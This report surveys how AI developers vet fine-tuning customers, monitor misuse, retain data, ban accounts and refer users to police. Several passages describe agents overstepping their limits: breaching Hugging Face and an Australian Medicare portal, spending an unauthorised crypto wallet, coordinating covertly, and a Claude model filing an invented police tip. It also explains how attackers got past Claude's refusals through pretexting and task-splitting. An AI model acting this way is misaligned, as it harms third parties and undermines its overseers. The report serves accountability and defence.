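The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. One of its indicators covers protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. The indicator distinguishes hosted fine-tuning, where the provider's filters stay active, from the release of weights, where users may be able to disable every protection.

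| Company | Weights of its strongest models | What else the index records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | Hosted fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, with safeguards |
| OpenAI | Protected | Hosted fine-tuning of older models, now closing; open weights for weaker models |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Hosted fine-tuning of some Gemini models, with safeguards; open weights for Gemma |
| Meta | Protected | Open weights for earlier Llama models, without tamper-resistant safeguards |
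| xAI | Protected | Open weights for Grok 1, without tamper-resistant safeguards |
| Alibaba Cloud | Protected | Open weights for other Qwen models, without tamper-resistant safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | Released | No tamper-resistant safeguards |

The index is more useful for showing who releases weights than for judging hosted services. It doesn't describe the safeguards it credits to Anthropic and Google, or mention OpenAI's 13 categories of test. According to its explanation of the indicator, supervised fine-tuning "preserves core safety guardrails". That may be true of filters outside the model, but the studies of fine-tuning show that the model's own refusals can weaken. The index covers nine companies but not Microsoft or Amazon, so it leaves out Microsoft's GPT-5 service.

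### Do developers vet customers or withhold the models?

Developers mostly withhold the models from customers who want to fine-tune them. OpenAI's eligibility rules depend on whether a customer has used fine-tuning before. This keeps out anyone who opens a new account to misuse the service, but past use doesn't show that a customer is trustworthy. Microsoft requires ordinary fine-tuning customers to have a cloud subscription, a project and the right user role. These are conditions for using its platform and don't check what a customer intends to do.

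The main exception is GPT-5, which customers can fine-tune only by invitation. Microsoft gives no criteria for an invitation and tells interested customers only to contact their account team. It could be restricting access for safety, to favor commercially valuable customers or because it has limited capacity.

OpenAI vets customers much more strictly for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, than for fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning GPT-4.1 could produce a model that refuses less on many subjects. The difference in vetting is easier to defend as long as the models open to fine-tuning are much weaker than those in Daybreak.

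Screening and testing are documented at Microsoft and OpenAI, while Anthropic and Google have only stated that they have safeguards. The documented tests focus on harms such as hate and self-harm, so a developer that let customers fine-tune its strongest model would also need to test whether their training had made the model more willing to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

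## How do developers detect misuse and failures after release?

After releasing a model, developers can check requests as they arrive, compare them later, have staff investigate suspicious accounts, and act on reports from outsiders. Software does nearly all of this work, because ChatGPT and Claude receive far more messages than people could read.

### From one request to an investigation

Safety classifiers check a request before or while the model answers it. They run on all traffic, so they have to be fast and use little computation. The "constitutional classifiers" that Anthropic presented in January 2025 increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%. In a version from January 2026, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which analyzes both the request and the answer. This cut the extra computation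 to about 1%.

A classifier can block a request, send it to a weaker model (as with Claude Fable 5), or let the answer through and flag the conversation for later analysis.

The later analysis can cover many conversations from the same account. For models that operate a computer, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. For example, a single request to click on an advertisement looks innocent, but hundreds suggest fraud.

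Both methods work best when the developer knows what to look for. Anthropic built another system, Clio, to show how people use Claude without analysts reading each conversation. It works in four steps:

1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary that leaves out private details.
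4. The system drops groups that contain too few users and arranges the rest by theme for analysts to explore.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, whose conversations broke Anthropic's rules only when taken together. Clio also showed that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and fights in *Dungeons & Dragons*. However, the minimum group size that protects privacy could also hide a lone attacker whose requests resemble nobody else's.

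Human investigators take over when an alert looks serious. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates cases of misuse, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Investigators can connect accounts that share payment details or internet addresses and look for the same methods elsewhere. Anthropic also updates its classifiers based on how people use its models.

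In an outline of its safety measures, OpenAI (2025) listed threat intelligence reports, public reports on enforcement and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API let it keep requests and answers for 55 days to look for abuse. In November 2025, the company's threat intelligence group described a hacker linked to China who got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a hacking competition.

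Outsiders sometimes find what a developer's own monitoring has missed. For example, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5. A victim of an attack may also have evidence that never passed through the model.

### Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations and 1 in a million is malicious. Its classifier detects 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

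| | Conversations | Flagged by the classifier | Still flagged after a second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | About 98 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |

Only about 1 in 1,000 alerts from the first classifier is real. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all.

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

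*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When malicious conversations are much rarer than false alarms, this is roughly *pd*/*f*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one real alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 50,000 false ones.

The second filter in the table also detects 99% of malicious conversations, but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives. About 1 in 11 of its alerts is real, and a dozen reviewers could check all the alerts in a day.

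This only works if the two filters make mistakes independently. Many false alarms might come from novelists writing about terrorists, and a second filter that reads the same text could easily make the same mistake. If it wrongly flagged half the harmless conversations it received, 50,000 false alarms would remain. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the second filter different information, such as the account's history.

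The 99% detection rate is also optimistic. Developers measure detection on attacks they know about, and attackers change their methods when one stops working.

Monitoring is much easier when misuse is common. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were malicious, the first classifier alone would produce about 99,000 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones. The same classifier would be far more useful against common misuse, such as spam, than against rare misuse, such as planning a biological attack.

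False alarms also limit what a developer can do automatically. Closing every flagged account could punish 100,000 innocent people to stop 99 guilty ones. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model, as Fable 5's classifiers do, causes much less harm when the classifier is wrong.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude that turned out to be an attempt to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, and published its account that November.

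The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with ordinary hacking tools. People chose the targets, and Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by value. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Anthropic reported that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack.

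The attackers got past Claude's refusals by telling it they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. They also split the work into small technical tasks, each of which could have come from a real security tester. Checks on individual requests therefore failed to stop the operation, but Anthropic could see more by looking at the activity as a whole. The attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which was one sign of automation.

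Anthropic did not explain exactly what first drew its attention or say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. It investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company also warned the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and added new classifiers. By then the attackers had succeeded in a small number of cases.

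Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations use to search their own systems for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers could get so much out of models that often refuse or frustrate everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to win regulation that would hurt open-weight models.

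The lack of technical traces is the most serious of these objections, because without them outsiders could not check who was responsible or how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The account advertised Claude's abilities, but it also disclosed that a hostile state had used Anthropic's product to break into other organisations, which companies are usually reluctant to admit. It reported Claude's failures too, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

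Later cases make the basic account more plausible. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This doesn't confirm the 2025 figure of 80 to 90%, which is still based on records that only Anthropic has seen.

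### Attacks split into harmless-looking parts

Developers can often recognise an attack by combining signals that are too weak on their own. For example, a classifier might flag 20% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an honest programmer's. It would miss most of the attacker's requests, and blocking everything it flagged would annoy many programmers.

Suppose each person makes 20 requests, and the developer investigates anyone with at least three flags. If the flags are independent, this rule catches about 79% of attackers and only 0.1% of honest programmers. Real flags aren't fully independent, since a programmer who works on security may trigger many of them, but combining them still usually works much better than a single check.

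To detect misuse that no single request reveals, a developer has to keep some record of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work. Espionage and data extortion can also become visible only across many requests.

An attacker can make misuse harder to detect by spreading the work over several accounts, or by using different developers' models for different steps so that no single developer can see all of them.

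### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Many businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle confidential information. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't later compare that request with others.

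Anthropic ended this option by default for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It now keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the rule also applies to their successors, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Businesses can still use older Claude models without retention. Nothing changed for people on ordinary consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

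Anthropic's staff can't read the stored business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag a conversation, and each access goes into a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers in regulated industries found these terms difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns of misuse. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic put the system into public beta in November.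 In the meantime, it let eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications.

OpenAI kept zero data retention for its frontier models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which the company was testing with early customers and planned to start rolling out in September. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

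| Arrangement | Who stores the content | What the automated checks cover | Who learns about a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Patterns across requests | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers may read the content |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Patterns across requests | The customer |
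| OpenAI's existing zero data retention | Not OpenAI | Each interaction separately | OpenAI, without the content |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | Patterns across interactions | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only the type and severity |

The new systems suit a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose API key is stolen, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. They seem less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker. Under Anthropic's design, such a customer would receive the warning about its own behaviour, though Anthropic still applies its classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic and can withdraw the temporary exemption from retention. OpenAI would learn that something was wrong, but its staff could not read the conversation to check whether the alert was false. This is a serious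 limitation when most alerts about rare misuse are false, and it makes the choice of eligible customers more important.

In both systems, an automated monitor has to read the decrypted conversations to find patterns, even if no employee reads them. Customers therefore have to trust the monitor and whoever operates it.

Cloud platforms divide the information further. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company keeps the stored data, and Pogorelec reports that it also runs the monitoring under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. An attacker with one account at Anthropic and another at Amazon might look harmless to both companies unless they share what they find.

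### When the model itself misbehaves

In the 2023 survey, experts endorsed monitoring both "deployed systems" and how people use them. Monitoring the systems themselves has become more important as developers sell agents, which carry out long tasks and can cause damage even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

OpenAI now monitors some of its customers' agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews a model's reasoning and actions to check whether the model is following the user's instructions, for example when it handles sensitive data or deletes something. The system can stop a conversation, but it doesn't approve each action in advance, so an agent may do damage before the system stops it.

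Coverage also depends on the customer's technical choices. OpenAI monitors requests through its newer Responses API, but can stop the agent automatically only if the customer's software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. Requests through the older Chat Completions API get other safety checks but not this monitoring.

Developers can also learn about failures from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study users' responses and find problems nobody had thought to test for. This should work well when users complain, but it is less likely to catch a failure that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

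OpenAI's worst known failures of 2026 happened inside the company, mostly while it was training or testing agents. OpenAI created a public page of incidents after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the page had 19 entries by 16 October. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

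In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead. An automated monitor that read this reasoning could have flagged the behaviour much earlier.

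OpenAI already had such a monitor for its internal coding agents. AiNews reports that the system, built on GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of sessions and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, and others that they had not. But the incidents on the public page came largely from training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such runs only after those incidents.

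After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also announced that it had started evaluating an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that this should be standard and was surprised the company wasn't already doing it. His criticism seems fair, since developers already knew from the espionage case that a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to an attack.

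### The Medicare breach

The slowest part of the response can come after a developer has found the problem. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. The agent failed to get into one Australian health agency's private data, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

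Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the company's response from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company did not contact Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

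OpenAI emailed its warning to an address meant for tips from the public. Government staff noticed it about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

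Outsiders discovered other incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. A group of researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks but said it had kept quiet because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported that researchers also found the agents leaving each other links on a chemistry teacher's wiki and exchanging more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Outsiders could find this activity because it left traces on public websites, but they would have had little chance of noticing an agent that only read data.

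On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The process covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI also wrote that the industry had not solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

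Anthropic, like OpenAI, has this problem. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. These numbers depend on how much each company publishes as well as how its models behave, so a company with no cases in the list may have disclosed none.

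### Effects on society

The survey statement on monitoring also covered a system's impact on society. Developers have published more about this since 2023, mostly in studies that use software to classify large numbers of conversations. For example, a 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists found that 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. In 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations and found that people sought support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude.

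In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 800,000 other users, so a small error could greatly change the estimate.

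Developers also can't tell from conversation logs how people's lives change. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with nearly 1,000 participants, those who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. Finding out would require studies that follow people outside the chat, and governments or universities may be better placed to run them than companies studying their own products.

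### How far have developers adopted monitoring?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all described real cases of misuse found on their services, so their misuse monitoring counts as documented. xAI announced filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons in 2025, which counts as stated rather than documented. Anthropic and OpenAI are also documented as monitoring their models' own behaviour and researching the models' social effects.

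Published cases show that a company caught someone, but not how many others it missed. A developer could estimate this by having testers secretly carry out realistic attacks on its live service. It could then publish the share of attacks its monitoring detected and how long detection took, while withholding details that would help attackers.

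## What happens to users caught misusing a model?

Published rules list many possible responses to a user caught misusing a model, but mostly leave the choice to the developer.

| Response | Typical reason | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, or passing the request to a weaker model | One request looks harmful | Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a weaker model answers |
| Warning | A possible violation | Nothing definite |
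| Limiting or suspending access | A more serious or repeated violation | Nothing definite |
| Banning the account | Severe or repeated violations, or use from an unsupported country | A way to appeal |
| Telling other companies | Scams and campaigns that use several services | Nothing definite |
| Suing | Groups that profit from stolen or resold access | Nothing definite |
| Informing the police | Danger to someone's life | OpenAI has described its threshold; Anthropic has not published one |

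The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which US companies must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" warn users, stop them sharing content, or limit or end their access. It considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record, but doesn't set a number of warnings before a ban. It "may" give a banned user its reasons and "may" reassess the case on appeal, but it firmly commits only to reversing the decision if the appeal succeeds.

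Anthropic's rules are similar. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations and breaches of the terms of service among the grounds for a ban. Users can appeal through a form, and those with consumer accounts can still log in after a ban to export their data.

Developers have good reason to keep some discretion over how they respond to misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that much suspicious activity, such as translating a text or building a website, could be the work of either an ordinary user or a criminal. If users were allowed a fixed number of strikes, attackers would also know how much they could get away with. But discretion makes it hard for users to tell whether a developer has treated them like everyone else.

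### How many accounts do developers ban?

Anthropic publishes totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column is calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
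| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but the company doesn't break them down by reason. Some of the increase could come from growth in Claude's use, or from action against the fraudulent accounts behind distillation. The totals count accounts, not people, and a single reseller can run thousands of accounts.

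Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. When Anthropic (2025) published the total for early 2025, it mentioned only violations of its usage policy. For the second half of the year, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That might explain part of the rise in late 2025, but not the much larger rise that followed.

The higher success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. It reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, but the share of mistaken bans could be higher because most banned users never appealed. If Anthropic was wrong as often about users who didn't appeal as about those who did, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably much lower, since people running fraudulent accounts have little reason to appeal. The totals also don't show how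 many banned users came back with new accounts.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079, but gives no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes enforcement data for the European Union, but the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against the same piece of content.

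OpenAI has wrongly deactivated some accounts. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on the company's forum, rvarella complained that it was rejecting appeals without explanation after a technical fault. A reply confirmed that the fault had deactivated some accounts by mistake and told affected users to contact support, but didn't say how many accounts were affected.

### The operations OpenAI banned in 2026

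OpenAI reveals more about individual cases, especially covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. It uses the Breakout Scale to rate their impact from 1 to 6, based on how far each operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

| Reported | Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Chinese campaign against US data centres | Comments and images about electricity prices | No number given; no meaningful spread |
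| June | Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs | Comments and cartoons criticising the United States | 1 |
| August | Russian-run "International Burke Institute" | Social media posts promoting its website | Low 3 |
| October | Russian-run "Social Research Center" in Latin America | Internal reports, fake leaked documents and audio scripts | 5 |
| October | Iranian network of fake journalists | Editing articles, pitching them to editors and writing comments | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

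OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the two Chinese cases. The people behind the data centre campaign probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher household bills. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident. It refused, but they could keep using it for other work until OpenAI banned them.

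The Russian operation in August was more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute claimed to be based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operation's social media posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

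OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers the Russian and Iranian fronts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) describes how the Russian operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

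Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, and that one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign ran for more than a year.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, but operators in both countries connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The Iranian operators used VPNs too. Blocking a country may put off casual users, but organised groups can easily get around it.

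These operations often had little impact, but OpenAI found many of the posts after the operators had published them, and most had failed to attract readers. The small impact therefore doesn't show that the bans worked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that the October cases were the first OpenAI considered high-impact, but that rating measures the whole operation rather than ChatGPT's contribution. OpenAI saw the Russian operators mainly writing reports to a superior, and in most cases didn't see them use its models to create campaign content.

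### Do bans stop an operation?

Some operations continue after a ban. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it calls Stop News. A year later, OpenAI reported in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that it had banned more accounts trying to make content for the same operation, and that the group had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic has seen resellers replace banned accounts within hours. Operators can also switch to running open-weight models on their own computers, which OpenAI says Chinese "cyber special operations" already favour.

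A ban also stops only the part of an operation that depends on the model. The Burke Institute could keep copying articles without ChatGPT. Much of the Social Research Center's material was original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

A developer can also lose information by banning an account. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute after investigating a few AI-generated posts, and it could read the Latin American operators' reports because the operators wrote them with ChatGPT. If they move elsewhere, OpenAI can no longer watch them this way.

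Bans probably achieve more when the developer also exposes the operation or tells others about it. An editor who knows a journalist is fake can reject the next article, whichever AI model wrote it. Companies can also help each other find misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp and later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

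OpenAI's reports on the June and August operations don't cover what the operators did after the bans, so there is little evidence on how often such groups give up. At least one, the group behind Stop News, did not. OpenAI could search for a banned group again six months later and publish what it found, though it would miss any activity on other companies' services.

A lawsuit can reach people and equipment that an account ban can't. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia. Microsoft said they had used API keys stolen from customers to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to their business. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and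 Vietnam.

The seizure disrupted the group in a way closing the stolen accounts would not have, and Microsoft reported that members began to blame one another. But a court in Virginia has little power over someone in Iran. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, so they work better against a few organised groups than against millions of individual accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

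O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI's automated system had detected the account in June 2025. According to the letter, staff then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police report.

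OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the police confirmed (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). After the police published the shooter's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, although the company had a system for detecting banned users who return. It gave the police that account too.

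The disagreement inside OpenAI is less well established. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm involved in the lawsuits against the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says British Columbia alleges that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement.

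O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. It could now report a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it consulted mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company had begun revising its criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, which was written just over two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary didn't say in the letter whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had already banned. If the new criteria were in place before February, rechecking those accounts might have led OpenAI to the shooter in time.

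Canadian ministers called their meeting with OpenAI "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. They asked for a direct line between the company and the police, which OpenAI promised to set up. It also promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

British Columbia went further and sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI would not give her government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026). One possible reason is OpenAI's policy on government requests, which requires valid legal process unless someone's life or physical safety is in danger (OpenAI,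 2026).

The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police eight months to investigate.

### When should a developer call the police?

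OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. The total is about one report for every 4 million users, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

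In one Florida case, a report from OpenAI helped police arrest a user. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says a 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT a plan to wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her. OpenAI's system flagged the conversations, and the company reported them to the FBI after human review. Local detectives compared them with threatening messages he had sent the woman and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years of probation.

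The detectives could make this comparison because they had evidence that OpenAI lacked. This is a good argument for reporting earlier, since a company can't visit someone's home or find out whether they own a gun. But the man had already been harassing his former girlfriend, so his case was much clearer than one based on a chat alone.

Anthropic has also reported users. In October, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In another case, a San Francisco user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticised the company for making two reports within six weeks without publishing a threshold for reporting.

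Wider reporting would also send the police to more people who pose no danger. Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 users with violent conversations in a year, and ten of them will attack someone. A strict threshold leads to 200 reports and catches three of the ten. A looser one leads to 5,000 reports and catches eight. With the looser threshold, the developer makes almost 1,000 more false reports for each additional attacker it catches.

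Whether reporting users to the police is worthwhile depends partly on how the police respond. A phone call or a visit from a mental health worker may do little harm, but armed officers at the door could be frightening or even dangerous. OpenAI has argued that reporting people too often could distress young users if officers arrived unannounced. That concern is reasonable, but it is as much a reason for a gentler police response as for fewer reports.

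People may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot if they fear being reported, including some who might have accepted advice to seek help. Crime novelists and people who study terrorism could become more cautious too. US law allows companies to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but doesn't set detailed standards for when to do so. Private companies therefore decide which conversations the police see, with little outside oversight.

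Letting a model contact the police by itself would be the worst option. In October, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, a Claude model had invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

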